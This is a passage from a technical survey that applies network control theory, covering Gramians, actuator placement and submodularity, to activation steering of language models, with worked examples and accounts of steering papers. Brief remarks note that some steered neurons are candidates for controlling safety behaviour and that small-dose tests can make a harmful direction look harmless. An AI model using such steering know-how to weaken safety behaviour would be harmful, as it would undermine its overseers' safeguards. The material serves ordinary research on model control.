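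Even much higher precision would have saved few inputs, because removing inputs makes the Gramian exponentially worse, while each extra digit of precision makes up for only a fixed factor. Choosing the nodes with the most or fewest links, rather than at random, also made almost no difference.

The paths that did reach their targets were often very long. Sun and colleagues had proved that some nearby targets can be reached only by a detour, and Sun and Motter measured these detours. With inputs at 15% of the nodes, the average path to a target 0.01 units away was about 100,000 units long. The star with nearly identical leaves is a small example of such a detour, since its leaves go up to 200 on the way to 1 and −1.

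These results also matter for the dispute over driver counts. Sun and Motter point out that whether nodes have their own dynamics affects the number of inputs needed in practice much less than it affects the theoretical minimum. Their 20% figure applies to one family of random networks, with arbitrary targets and a strict standard of accuracy, so it is not a general rule about how many inputs a network needs.

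### Fewer drivers, longer chains

Structural controllability considers only a network's wiring, and by that measure networks that need fewer drivers are easier to control. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) found in *The paradox of controlling complex networks* that these networks were often the hardest to control in practice. They generated random networks and varied the direction of the links between well-connected and poorly connected nodes. Networks with random link directions needed the fewest drivers, but when they averaged six or eight links per node, almost none had a Gramian well-conditioned enough to reach the target accurately.

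They attribute the high energy needed with few drivers to distance. A control chain is the shortest path from a driver to another node, and the longest one ends at the node farthest from any driver. With fewer drivers, the chains tend to be longer. Because the energy rises roughly exponentially with chain length, the longest chain accounts for most of the total. For a simple chain of more than seven nodes, the calculation was too ill-conditioned to meet their standard.

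Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Energy scaling and reduction in controlling complex networks*, applied this idea to 17 real networks that earlier researchers had used to count drivers. With inputs only on a minimum driver set, 15 of the 17 needed unrealistically large amounts of energy. Adding an input at the middle of each longest chain reduced the energy by several orders of magnitude in the networks with the largest requirements. Adding the same number of inputs at random places usually helped much less. In an electrical circuit with seven capacitors in a row, one extra input cut physical energy use by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

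Shortening control chains may not always require extra inputs, because a network often has many minimum driver sets and some have shorter chains than others. Alizadeh, Pósfai and Ghasemi (2023), in *Input node placement restricting the longest control chain*, looked for the smallest set of inputs that makes a network structurally controllable while keeping every chain below a chosen length. In their seven-node example, a maximum matching gives two inputs and a longest chain of four links. Limiting chains to two links takes three inputs, one in a different place. For many real networks, they could shorten the longest chain by moving inputs and adding few or none.

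Finding the best set is NP-complete, so they used an approximate method for large networks. Chain length is also only a rough guide to energy because it doesn't account for the weights. In the star, both leaves are one link from the hub whether reaching the target takes an energy of 481 or 49,801.

### Choosing actuators under an energy limit

A designer who knows the weights can include energy in the choice of nodes from the start. Tzoumas, Rahimian and colleagues (2014), in *Minimal Actuator Placement with Bounds on Control Effort*, look for the smallest set of actuators whose Gramian satisfies

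log det(W⁻¹) ≤ E

where E is a limit that the designer sets. The determinant, det, is the product of the eigenvalues. A larger det W means that one unit of energy can take the network to a larger volume of states, so the condition requires this volume to be at least a certain size.

The problem is NP-hard, because it includes Olshevsky's minimal controllability problem as the case in which E is unlimited.

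A good approximation is possible because actuators have diminishing returns. In the star with self-weights 0.5 and 0.4, adding an actuator to the first leaf multiplies det W by 153 if only the hub already has one, but by just 3 if the second leaf has one too. A benefit with this property, such as log det W, is called submodular. The corresponding cost, log det(W⁻¹), is supermodular, because each new actuator reduces it by less when more are already in place.

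This suggests a greedy algorithm, which builds the set one actuator at a time:

1. Start with no actuators.
2. For every unused node, calculate how much an actuator there would reduce the cost.
3. Add the node that reduces it most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cost is within the limit.

In the star, the algorithm would choose the hub first. It would then choose the first leaf, which multiplies det W by 153, rather than the second, which multiplies it by 149.

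The first few actuators usually don't make a network controllable. W then has a zero eigenvalue, so the energy cost is infinite and the algorithm can't compare one choice with another. Tzoumas and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling W and adding a small number ε to each eigenvalue. They prove that the cost remains supermodular and that, if ε is small enough, any set within the limit makes the network controllable.

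They also prove that the greedy set is at most O(log n) times as large as the smallest possible set, meaning a constant times the logarithm of the number of nodes. The proof requires fairly mild conditions, including that the limit isn't too close to the best value achievable with an actuator on every node. For 1,000 nodes, the natural logarithm is about 7, so ignoring constants, the algorithm might choose 70 actuators where 10 would do, although it may usually do much better.

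Assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for the placement problem can guarantee a factor much better than logarithmic. Computer scientists have proved this limit for set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. The limit also applies to placement because set cover is a special case of it.

### Which measures have diminishing returns

The guarantee depends on the choice of log det W as the measure. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) examines several measures for the related problem of placing a fixed number of actuators as well as possible. If the measure is submodular and never falls when an actuator is added, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible improvement. It often does much better. In a random network, its choice of 7 actuators from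 25 candidates beat 99.93% of the possible sets.

The table includes one later correction to their results.

| Measure | What it describes | Diminishing returns? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of W (sum of its eigenvalues) | Average ease of movement | Each actuator adds a fixed amount |
| Rank of W | Number of dimensions within reach | Yes |
| Log det W | Volume of states within reach of one unit of energy | Yes |
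| Trace of W⁻¹ | Average energy | Not always |
| Smallest eigenvalue of W | Energy for the hardest direction | Not always |

The trace of W is the easiest to optimise, since the designer can score each node separately and take the highest scores. But the trace can be large even when one direction is unreachable, if a few others are very easy to reach. Pasqualetti and colleagues found that maximising it often selects nodes that perform poorly in the worst case.

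The smallest eigenvalue measures the worst case directly, but the gains from adding actuators don't always diminish. In a three-node example from Summers and colleagues, adding an actuator to the third node increases the smallest eigenvalue by 0.001 if only the second node already has one, and by 0.033 if the first two nodes do. An actuator may be almost useless until another is in place, so a greedy algorithm that adds one at a time can miss the combination.

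Olshevsky (2016), in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*, found a mistake in Summers and colleagues' proof that average energy also has diminishing returns. The proof assumed that if one matrix is larger than another, in the sense used for Gramians, then its square is larger too, which is true of positive numbers but not of matrices. In Olshevsky's counterexample, adding the same two inputs reduces the average energy by 0.003449 when the system already has two others, and by 0.003509 when it has those and one more. The difference is tiny, but it invalidates the guarantee. A survey, *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), accepts the correction and lists as an open question how far energy measures can depart from diminishing returns.

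The error also affects *Minimal Actuator Placement with Optimal Control Constraints* (Tzoumas, Rahimian and colleagues, 2015), which reported that the energy needed to move between two given states is supermodular too. This can't be true for every pair of states, because the energies for a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the trace of W⁻¹, which is not supermodular. The guarantee for log det W is unaffected because its proof compares the inverses of matrices, not their squares.

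Even that guarantee doesn't limit the worst-case energy. A two-node Gramian with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 has the same determinant as one with eigenvalues 1 and 1, but moving the state in its hardest direction takes 100 times as much energy.

### Steering only part of the state

Much of this energy is needed because every node must reach a chosen value. Target control steers only selected outputs, y = Cx, where C specifies which parts of the state to control. The energy formula is the same, with the smaller matrix CWCᵀ in place of W. A network that fails Kalman's test may still allow target control, because its unreachable directions may not affect the chosen outputs.

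*Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino, 2016) gives a three-node example in which steering all the nodes takes an energy of 382 and steering one takes 66.3. In simulations of larger networks, the worst-case energy fell roughly exponentially as the share of nodes with a target was reduced from 100% to 10%. The reduction was greatest in sparse and uneven networks, which also take the most energy to control in full. These simulations placed inputs on about half of the nodes, so they are weaker evidence about what a handful of inputs can do.

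The saving also depends on which output someone wants to steer. In the star with self-weights 0.5 and 0.4, an operator who drives only the hub could choose any of these goals:

| Goal after three steps | Least energy |
|---|---|
| First leaf at 1 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two leaves at 1 | 0.83 |
| First leaf 2 higher than the second | 400 |
| Full state (0, 1, −1) | 481 |

Each of the first three goals concerns a single number, but the third takes almost as much energy as controlling the full state because it requires movement in the direction in which the network is hardest to move. The first takes little energy partly because it allows the second leaf to take any value. The lowest-energy inputs for it, 0.4, 0.8 and 0, move the first leaf to 1 and the second to 0.96. Keeping the second leaf at 0 would raise the energy from 0.8 to 116.

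## How far a language model can be treated as a controllable system

To apply these results to a language model, researchers first have to decide what counts as time, as the matrix A and as an input. The usual choice is to treat each layer as one time step and the residual stream as the state. Steering then adds an input at one or more layers:

x(k+1) = φₖ(x(k)) + Bₖu(k)

φₖ is layer k's full effect on the residual stream, the columns of Bₖ are the directions in which someone can push the stream at that layer, and u(k) gives the strength of the push in each direction. In ordinary single-layer steering, Bₖ has one column, the steering direction v, at the steered layer and is zero at all other layers.

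The layers are nonlinear, so the theory needs a linear approximation. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each number in its output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. If Aₖ is the Jacobian at some reference activation, a small deviation δ from the reference path obeys

δ(k+1) ≈ Aₖδ(k) + Bₖu(k)

This is the linear model from before, except that A and B now differ from layer to layer. Kalman's dimension count still works. Each direction at each layer adds at most one dimension to the set of reachable final states. In the hypothetical model with 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, steering along one direction per layer can reach at most 32 dimensions, and reaching all 4,096 would take at least 128 directions per layer.

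Counting drivers from the pattern of connections alone would miss this limit. Almost every entry of a layer's Jacobian is non-zero, so a maximum matching covers the whole residual stream and the formula gives a single driver, but that driver would need thousands of layers to control the stream.

### Where a transformer departs from the theory

A transformer has only a few dozen layers, so results about long-run behaviour may not apply. The exponential energy bound that Pasqualetti and colleagues proved also assumes that activity dies away, whereas the residual stream by default keeps what is added to it. Besides the steps from layer to layer, the model has a second, slower timescale, because it runs through all its layers again for every token, and each run takes as input the text that earlier runs produced.

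The dynamics also change with every prompt, because a Jacobian depends on the activation at which it is computed. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, shows this in feed-forward networks with a handful of neurons. Moon linearised each network around one input and computed the controllability Gramian of its neurons. In a network with four hidden neurons, the easiest neuron to move took about a hundredth as much energy as the hardest. When an input put neurons on the flat part of their response curves, they became harder to move, and a different group of neurons dominated the path from input to output. These toy networks have no attention, but transformer neurons have similar response curves.

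Normalisation is a more serious departure from linearity. Before each attention or feed-forward block, the model rescales a copy of the stream to a standard length, so the block's output depends on the stream's direction and hardly at all on its length. Doubling an input to a linear system doubles its effect, but a very large push along v in a transformer mostly makes the stream longer. Once the stream points almost exactly along v, pushing harder changes little in the next block's input.

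The last difference makes control easier. Someone who steers a model usually wants to change one behaviour, not to set thousands of numbers, so this is target control. Suppose that the final layer's score for the behaviour is c·x, where c is a fixed list of weights. A dose α at layer k then changes the score by roughly

α × c·(A_L … Aₖ₊₁v)

where A_L is the last layer's Jacobian. One direction is enough unless the later layers turn v into something perpendicular to c. Everything else in the state can drift, as the second leaf of the star did when the operator cared only about the first, and this drift is one source of steering's side effects.

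### How much a layer's Jacobian varies

A linear controller would need little computation at run time if each layer's Jacobian stayed roughly the same from prompt to prompt, because its designer could compute everything once in advance. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested whether the Jacobians stay this similar in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. At each layer, they computed 50 Jacobians at activations from different prompts and compared them in pairs.

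Every layer's Jacobian stretched a few directions far more than the rest. The comparison used only these directions and scored their match from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. With unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were lower in between. With prompts about a single concept, "cloud", the middle layers scored around 0.5. Three other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

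So a Jacobian computed on one prompt approximates the Jacobian for another prompt well in the model's early and late layers, but only roughly in the middle layers. The score leaves out the many directions that a layer stretches only a little, so two Jacobians could differ in all of those directions and still score well.

The linear approximation can become less accurate as the stream moves further from its intended path. If a layer's response curves smoothly, the error is at most ½L‖δ‖², where L measures the curvature and ‖δ‖ is the size of the deviation, so doubling the deviation can quadruple the error. Skifstad and colleagues estimated L for each layer of Gemma-2-2B from sample runs and used it to calculate how far a steered activation could stray from its intended path. Ten test runs stayed within that limit at every layer, but because L was estimated from samples, the limit is not guaranteed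 to hold for other prompts.

### Steering with feedback

Ordinary steering is open-loop, meaning that it adds the same vector whatever state the model is in. A closed-loop controller measures the state first and adjusts. Skifstad and colleagues built one with the linear quadratic regulator, a method that Kalman introduced in 1960. It chooses the inputs that minimise a weighted sum of two costs, the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the inputs. The second cost is a form of control energy. At each layer, their controller adds

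uₖ = (βₖ* − vₖ·xₖ) Kₖvₖ

Here vₖ is the concept's direction at layer k, scaled to length 1, and vₖ·xₖ is how far the current activation lies along it. The target βₖ* is a multiple of the distance between the average activations for the two contrasting sets of examples, because activations are larger at some layers than at others. The matrix Kₖ is computed from the Jacobians of this layer and the later ones, so it accounts for how those layers will change the push.

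The term in brackets is the feedback. The two-dimensional sentiment example shows its effect, if Kₖ is simply the identity matrix and the target score is 2.5:

| Sentence | Score before | After a fixed dose of 0.5 | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly negative | −2.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Mildly negative | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Positive | 2.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

The fixed dose moves every sentence by 2.5, which leaves one barely positive and pushes another to about twice the score of any natural example. Feedback moves each sentence only as far as needed and pulls the last one back slightly. The real controller generally stops short of the target because it must also keep its inputs small.

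To test the controller on harmless concepts, the researchers prompted several models with "Once upon a time" 500 times per concept, and another language model judged whether each story contained the concept. Raising the target increased the share of stories containing the concept, although the relationship between target and share varied by concept. The controller can also target several concepts at once.

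The design assumes that an input can push the stream in any direction at every layer, which is the opposite of sparse control. But Kₖ and vₖ are both fixed in advance, so at each layer the finished controller pushes only along the single direction Kₖvₖ, and feedback sets the strength. This amounts to ordinary steering with a better-chosen direction and a strength that adapts to the prompt. Computing the Jacobians takes a lot of memory, and the results are sensitive to how the designer weights the two cost terms.

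### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) connects steering to an older and simpler kind of controller, used in thermostats and cruise control. The paper treats the difference between the average activations for wanted and unwanted text at each layer as an error. Steering adds a multiple of that difference, so it is a form of proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the current error.

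Proportional control has a well-known weakness. Suppose that each layer passes the error on unchanged but also adds 1 to it:

new error = old error − correction + 1

If each layer adds 1 to the error and the correction is half the error, the error settles at 2, where the correction offsets what the layer adds. A correction equal to the whole error leaves an error of 1. Some error always remains when the correction depends only on the current error, because with no error there would be no correction to offset what the next layer adds.

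An integral term removes this residue by adding a multiple of the sum of all past errors. The sum keeps changing until the error is zero, and by then it supplies the whole correction. It can also push the state past its target, so engineers add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues proved versions of these results for steering and tested them on a randomly initialised network of 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under proportional control the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

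Using all three terms instead of the proportional term alone brought a modest benefit in practice. On Gemma2-2B, a classifier labelled 4.17% of continuations toxic without steering, 0.68% with the best proportional method and 0.51% with all three terms. On Llama3-8B, the figures were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. On both models, the difference between the two steering methods is about as large as the spread across ten runs. The benefit may be small partly because a real model has too few layers for a small residual error to matter much.

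Skifstad and colleagues make the more basic objection that this method computes its errors in advance, as averages over a dataset, so the controller doesn't respond to the current prompt. That makes it open-loop by the usual definition. The three terms improve the vector that steering adds, but they don't provide feedback while the model is running.

### Testing controllability instead of assuming it

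All of this work assumes that the model can produce the desired output. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from Apple and two universities, tests that assumption. It treats the model as a black box and adapts two definitions from control theory. An output value is reachable from a starting prompt if some permitted input produces it. A set of values is controllable if all of them are reachable from every starting prompt. *GenCtrl* uses a relaxed version that requires this for at least 90% of starting prompts.

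With no equations to examine, they have to sample. For a continuous quantity such as how formal a text is, they first divide the range into N bins. To find every bin that turns up with probability at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples, or N if that is larger. With ten bins, a p of 5% and 95% confidence, this is 104 samples for one starting prompt. The toolkit repeats the process for many starting prompts and keeps only the values that all of them reached. The guarantee makes no assumptions about the model's internals, but it applies only to the chosen inputs, measurement and starting prompts.

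In one experiment, three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters had to write stories with a requested formality on a scale from 0 to 1. After each attempt, the model received a message giving the requested value, the value it had produced and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were, but SmolLM3-3B still wasn't. The models also tended to overshoot, even though each message showed how far off they were.

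Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models let users reliably reach a wider range of formality. Accuracy improved much less with size. When given no examples, even the largest model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for values picked at random. Results also depended on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an even or odd number or for a string of a given length.

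These experiments used prompts, so they don't show how controllable the same models are through activation steering. Steering might do better, because Mishra and colleagues proved that it almost surely produces states that no prompt can. A failure in these experiments also doesn't prove that a model can't produce the output. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some prompt could produce the values they asked for, so the failure was in a particular way of asking. Their definition is still a useful standard for steering, and it excludes a direction that works only on average or from most of the prompts in one dataset.

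### The dose window of a single neuron

In a linear model, the response stays proportional to the input, however large the input gets. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026), written at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studies what happens in a language model when a single neuron is steered with increasing strength. At some strength the behaviour may change, and at a higher one the text degenerates into repetition or scrambled words.

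The derivation uses a right-angled triangle. Let r be the residual stream, and let v be the list of numbers that the neuron adds to it in proportion to its activation. A dose t changes the stream to r + tv. With thousands of dimensions, r and v are almost always close to perpendicular, so they form the two short sides of the triangle. The ratio of those sides is

g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖ = t/B, where B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

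Liu calls B the coherence budget. It is a single number, unrelated to the input matrix B, and it is the dose at which the neuron's contribution is as long as the stream itself. Because the next block normalises the stream, only the new direction matters, and the angle θ between that direction and v is enough to describe it:

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

This starts at 0, reaches 0.71 when the dose t equals the budget, and approaches 1 as t grows. Measurements on six models matched the curve to two decimal places. That confirms the near-perpendicularity, from which the curve follows by trigonometry.

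Suppose that the behaviour changes when cos θ reaches a trigger value and the text collapses when it reaches a ceiling. A single neuron can then control the behaviour only if

trigger < ceiling

A neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B that switches the model's output from English to Chinese has a trigger of 0.32 and a ceiling of 0.84:

| Dose, as a multiple of the budget | cos θ | Output |
|---|---|---|
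| 0.1 | 0.10 | English |
| 0.34 | 0.32 | Switches to Chinese |
| 1 | 0.71 | Chinese |
| 1.55 | 0.84 | Collapses |

A neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B has a similar window. When Liu gave the model sums to complete, doses that took cos θ past about 0.3 made it multiply instead of add. The test was whether the number was right, so nobody had to judge what counts as a change of behaviour.

Both switches depended on the particular neuron. Liu tried ten random neurons with similar budgets in each of the two layers, and none caused the switch. The language neuron worked even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English, and the arithmetic neuron worked even after examples of addition.

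The trigger value also depends on how many tokens the model has generated. The arithmetic neuron never produced a product before the eighth token, and larger doses didn't make it appear sooner. The language neuron switched the first token at doses well inside its window but took much longer near the lower edge. It needed 96 tokens at a cos θ of 0.20 and one at 0.28. A trigger value is therefore meaningful only alongside the length of text at which it was measured.

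### How well the window can be predicted

Liu acknowledges that the inequality by itself is close to a definition of control. Its value depends on whether someone can work out the two thresholds before trying any doses.

The ceiling is the more predictable of the two. In five Qwen and Llama models, random neurons caused collapse at an average of 1.4 to 1.7 times the budget, which puts the ceiling between about 0.81 and 0.86. In Gemma-3-4B, collapse came at only 0.31 times the budget. Nearly all the length of that model's residual stream lies along one dimension, so a push that is small relative to the whole stream is large relative to the other dimensions, including those that do most of the computing. Predicting the ceiling for a new family of models therefore requires a measurement or two first.

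The trigger has no comparable theory, and Liu uses typical values for each kind of behaviour. Switches of language or arithmetic operation happen near 0.3, and broader decisions at higher values.

Liu tested the predictions on fifteen more neurons from five models, all candidates for controlling safety behaviour, and recorded each prediction before applying any dose. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers. An error of 0.14 hardly matters for the language neuron, whose window is 0.52 wide, but it does matter for some other neurons in the study, whose windows are only about 0.2 wide.

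The predictions of whether each neuron had a window were right for eleven of the fifteen neurons. Ten had one, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right for ten. The test thus supports the account of collapse fairly well but gives almost no support to the trigger estimates.

Two of the wrong predictions concerned neurons in the last tenth of the layers, where no dose changed behaviour before the text collapsed. Liu attributes this to too few layers remaining to turn the push into a decision, which is the same shortage of time steps described earlier.

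### Why gradients miss the neurons that work

A common way to find influential neurons is to compute a gradient, which estimates how much a behaviour's score would change per unit of a very small dose. It uses the same kind of linear approximation as the Jacobian. In a test on Qwen2.5-3B, the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of the four that Liu already knew could control the behaviour. The language neuron was in the bottom few percent by gradient, yet it switched the language for all 12 test prompts. The arithmetic neuron ranked last by gradient in a pool of 61 neurons.

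Part of the explanation is length. Neurons with a long v tend to get high gradient scores, but a long v also means a small budget, so these neurons make the text collapse early. The larger part is that a gradient measures the slope at a dose of zero, and a neuron can have almost no slope there and a large effect further on. Suppose that a behaviour appears when its score rises above zero, and that two neurons change the score like this:

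first neuron: −1 + 0.5g

second neuron: −1 + g²

At g = 0, the first neuron's slope is 0.5 and the second's is 0, so a gradient ranks the first higher. But the first neuron needs a dose of 2, and the text collapses at around 1.5, while the second needs only 1. According to Liu, real controllers resemble the second neuron because they push in a direction other than that of the new behaviour, and later layers amplify the push once it is large enough.

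Linearisation also wrongly suggests that the car in the parallel-parking example can't move sideways. A controller that relied only on Jacobians would likewise treat these neurons as useless. The two bodies of evidence are compatible because Skifstad and colleagues measured the directions that layers stretch most, while these neurons write in directions to which the model barely responds at first.

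Curvature is not a reliable replacement for the gradient. It ranked the arithmetic neuron first in the pool of 61, but in a scan of 200 others it picked out neurons with no effect on behaviour. It also failed to predict trigger values. Liu tested only next-token gradients, so methods that add up gradients along a range of doses might do better.

### Basins that correct errors

Later layers could also cancel a push instead of amplifying it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for such cancellation in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took an activation from ordinary text, gradually rotated it without changing its length, and passed each rotated version through several layers to measure how far the output moved per degree of rotation.

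The output moved relatively little near natural activations, so the layers were compressing small disturbances. It moved most at around 90 degrees. Between two natural activations, there was usually a ridge where the layers pulled neighbouring points apart. The researchers call the low areas basins and the ridges barriers. Artificial activations with the same averages and spread as natural ones mostly had no barrier between them.

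Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations partway through a model to see how the later layers would process them. At first, the layers treated these differently from natural activations, often shrinking them where they would have lengthened a natural one. The difference faded over the following layers, which they interpret as the model moving the state back towards the region that natural activations occupy. The evidence is indirect because it rests on how the activations' lengths changed. In many of the tests, the model also had almost no preceding text.

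If they are right, the effect of steering should change in three stages as the dose increases. After a small dose, the activation stays in its basin and later layers undo much of the change. A larger dose carries it over a barrier into a new basin, and the same layers then pull it towards the middle of that basin. A dose that is too large overshoots the new basin. This pattern matches the trigger and ceiling that Liu found by other means. It also implies that a test with only small doses could make a harmful direction look harmless.

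In a test of the idea, Llama 3.1 was steered from English to Chinese. The steering direction was the difference between the average layer 16 activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia pages. For each token, an adaptive method looked for the lowest point of the neighbouring basin along that direction and chose the dose needed to reach it. The table gives the share of next tokens that were Chinese and, in brackets, the share that were clearly in another script. The rest were neutral, such as punctuation.

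| How the dose was chosen | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference between the averages | 59.2% (17.2%) | 58.6% (18.7%) |
| Best fixed dose | 68.1% (11.2%) | 74.8% (8.2%) |
| Lowest point of the basin, for each token | 69.1% (10.6%) | 77.9% (6.6%) |
| Best dose for each token, found by trial | 79.1% (4.4%) | 82.4% (3.9%) |

Most of the improvement came from tuning the fixed dose. Aiming for the basin added one percentage point on Wikipedia and three on other web text, where the fixed dose had not been tuned. These gains are statistically significant, so the basins are somewhat related to what the model writes. But on Wikipedia the method remained ten points behind the best dose for each token, so the lowest point of a basin is often not the best target.

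Basins might also make a steered state easier to maintain. Sun and colleagues pointed out that keeping a network in a state where it wouldn't stay by itself generally requires an input at every node. But a model that has settled into Chinese may need no further input. When Liu stopped steering partway through an answer, the arithmetic neuron's effect mostly disappeared, but 83% to 100% of the language switches persisted. They persisted because of the text already written. When given an answer that began in Chinese, the model continued in Chinese without steering for 11 of 12 prompts.

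## Selecting a few internal sites to steer a behaviour

Most of the controllers described so far act on one layer or on all of them. Choosing a few sites from hundreds is a separate problem, which researchers have often solved partly by hand. *LocUS* (2026), for example, describes two earlier methods for picking attention heads to steer, both of which require manual tuning of the number of heads and the steering strength. Zhang instead treats the choice as a placement problem, much like choosing actuators for a linear network.

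The goal is target control, so Zhang's driver nodes need only move one measurable behaviour by a requested amount, while the driver nodes that Liu and Barabási describe must give full control over a network.

### Candidates, targets and the certificate

The behaviour has to be something that one number, or a short list of numbers, can measure. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". A suitable measure, or readout, is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If b(xᵢ) is the readout for prompt i and τᵢ is the value that someone wants, the requested displacement is

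qᵢ = τᵢ − b(xᵢ)

A prompt with a readout of −1 and a target of 3 has a requested displacement of 4. Listing the displacements for all the prompts gives q.

Each candidate is a pair of site and direction, and has a cost of at least 1. A designer can give some kinds of site higher costs than others. If every cost is 1, the total cost is the number of candidates used. An intervention gives each selected candidate v a strength βᵥ, which is the same for every prompt, and adds βᵥ times the candidate's direction to the activation at its site.

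The energy of an intervention is the average squared length of everything it adds:

E(β) = βᵀWβ

The entry in W for two candidates is the average inner product of their directions if they are at the same site, and zero otherwise. When each candidate has its own site and a direction of length 1, the energy is the sum of the squared strengths. This W describes only how large the inputs are, so it is different from the controllability Gramian, which is also written W.

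An intervention receives a certificate if it meets three conditions together:

target error: ‖q − F(β)‖ / ‖q‖ ≤ ε

off-target change: L(β) ≤ δ

energy: E(β) ≤ κ

F(β) is the displacement that the intervention produces in the real, nonlinear model. The target error is 0 if every readout reaches its target and 1 if the intervention does nothing. It can exceed 1 if the intervention moves the readouts further from their targets.

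Off-target change is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention, measured on a separate set of prompts. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If two tokens start out equally likely, a shift to 52% and 48% gives a KL divergence of about 0.0008, and a shift to 66% and 34% gives about 0.05. Zhang's reference limits are 0.4 for target error, 0.001 for off-target change and 2 for energy.

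The problem is then to find the smallest intervention that has a certificate. A certificate applies only to the prompts in the test sets.

### A linear approximation for choosing sites

One experiment has 576 candidates, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of eight, too many to test in the real model. Zhang therefore uses a linear approximation to propose a set, then checks it in the real model.

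For each prompt and candidate, the approximation needs one number, the rate at which the readout changes as the candidate's strength rises from zero. This is the readout's Jacobian at the site multiplied by the candidate's direction. A table of these numbers, G, has one column for each candidate and, if the readout is a single number, one row for each prompt. The approximation is

q ≈ Gβ

Choosing sites means finding a few columns of G whose weighted sum is close to q. Zhang proves that, for a given set of candidates, the approximation is off by at most ½L·E(β), where L measures how sharply the model's response curves. The energy limit therefore also limits this error.

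However, G contains only slopes at zero dose, so a selector that relies on it would miss neurons like the ones Liu found, which switch a behaviour only at higher doses. *TopoSteer* (2026), a method for choosing which layers to steer, notes that scores from the unsteered model may no longer describe the model once the first layer is steered, so it also includes a version that recomputes the scores after adding each layer. Zhang's two selection algorithms calculate G once, before any steering.

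### Driver-OMP and Coverage-Driver

Driver-OMP adapts orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method in signal processing for approximating a signal with a few components:

1. Start with no candidates, so that all of q remains to be explained.
2. Score each unused candidate by how closely its predicted effects line up with what remains.
3. Add the candidate with the highest score.
4. Recalculate the strengths of all the selected candidates together.
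5. Subtract their predicted effect from q to find what now remains.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until little remains, progress stalls or the budget runs out.

Before adjustments for cost and energy, a candidate's score is (g·r)²/‖g‖², where g is its column in G and r is what remains of q.

Coverage-Driver tries to give every prompt its share of the requested change:

1. For each candidate and prompt, calculate what share of the requested displacement the candidate would supply at strength 1. Count a push in the wrong direction as 0 and anything beyond the full displacement as 1.
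2. Start with no candidates.
3. Add the candidate that increases total coverage most, where no prompt's coverage can exceed 1.
4. Repeat step 3 until coverage reaches 95%, the gains become too small or the budget runs out.
5. Calculate the strengths of all the selected candidates together.

Suppose that two prompts have requested displacements of 4 and 1, and that the budget allows two of these three candidates:

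| Candidate | Effect on prompt 1 | Effect on prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 |

Each candidate has its own site and a direction of length 1, so the energy is the sum of the squared strengths.

Driver-OMP gives A a score of 16²/16 = 16, B a score of 5²/2 = 12.5 and C a score of 0.5²/0.25 = 1, so it adds A. At strength 1, A produces all of the change required on prompt 1, leaving (0, 1). B now scores only 0.5 because half of its effect falls on prompt 1. C still scores 1, so the algorithm adds it at strength 2. The predicted fit is exact, with an energy of 1 + 4 = 5.

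Coverage-Driver scores A at 1 + 0 = 1, B at 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and C at 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so it selects B first. A would then add 0.75 and C would add nothing, because B already covers prompt 2. It selects A next and sets the strengths to 0.75 for A and 1 for B. This fit is exact too, but the energy is only about 1.56.

With an energy limit of 2, only A and B together can match the request exactly. A and C could supply only half of what prompt 2 needs. Zhang's full Driver-OMP score has an energy term that penalizes weak candidates such as C. With the reference settings, the full score would add B after A. The multiple-choice and refusal experiments did not use this term.

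The last step is to run the real model. Suppose A and B actually move the two readouts by 3.4 and 1.2. The target error is then √(0.6² + 0.2²)/√17, or about 0.15, well within the limit of 0.4. The intervention would still have to pass the off-target test.

Coverage is submodular because a candidate adds less to a prompt that other candidates already cover. The 63% guarantee for greedy actuator placement therefore also applies to coverage. It assumes a limit only on the number of candidates, so it may not hold if candidates count unequally towards that limit, if the designer rules out some combinations or if the algorithm stops early.

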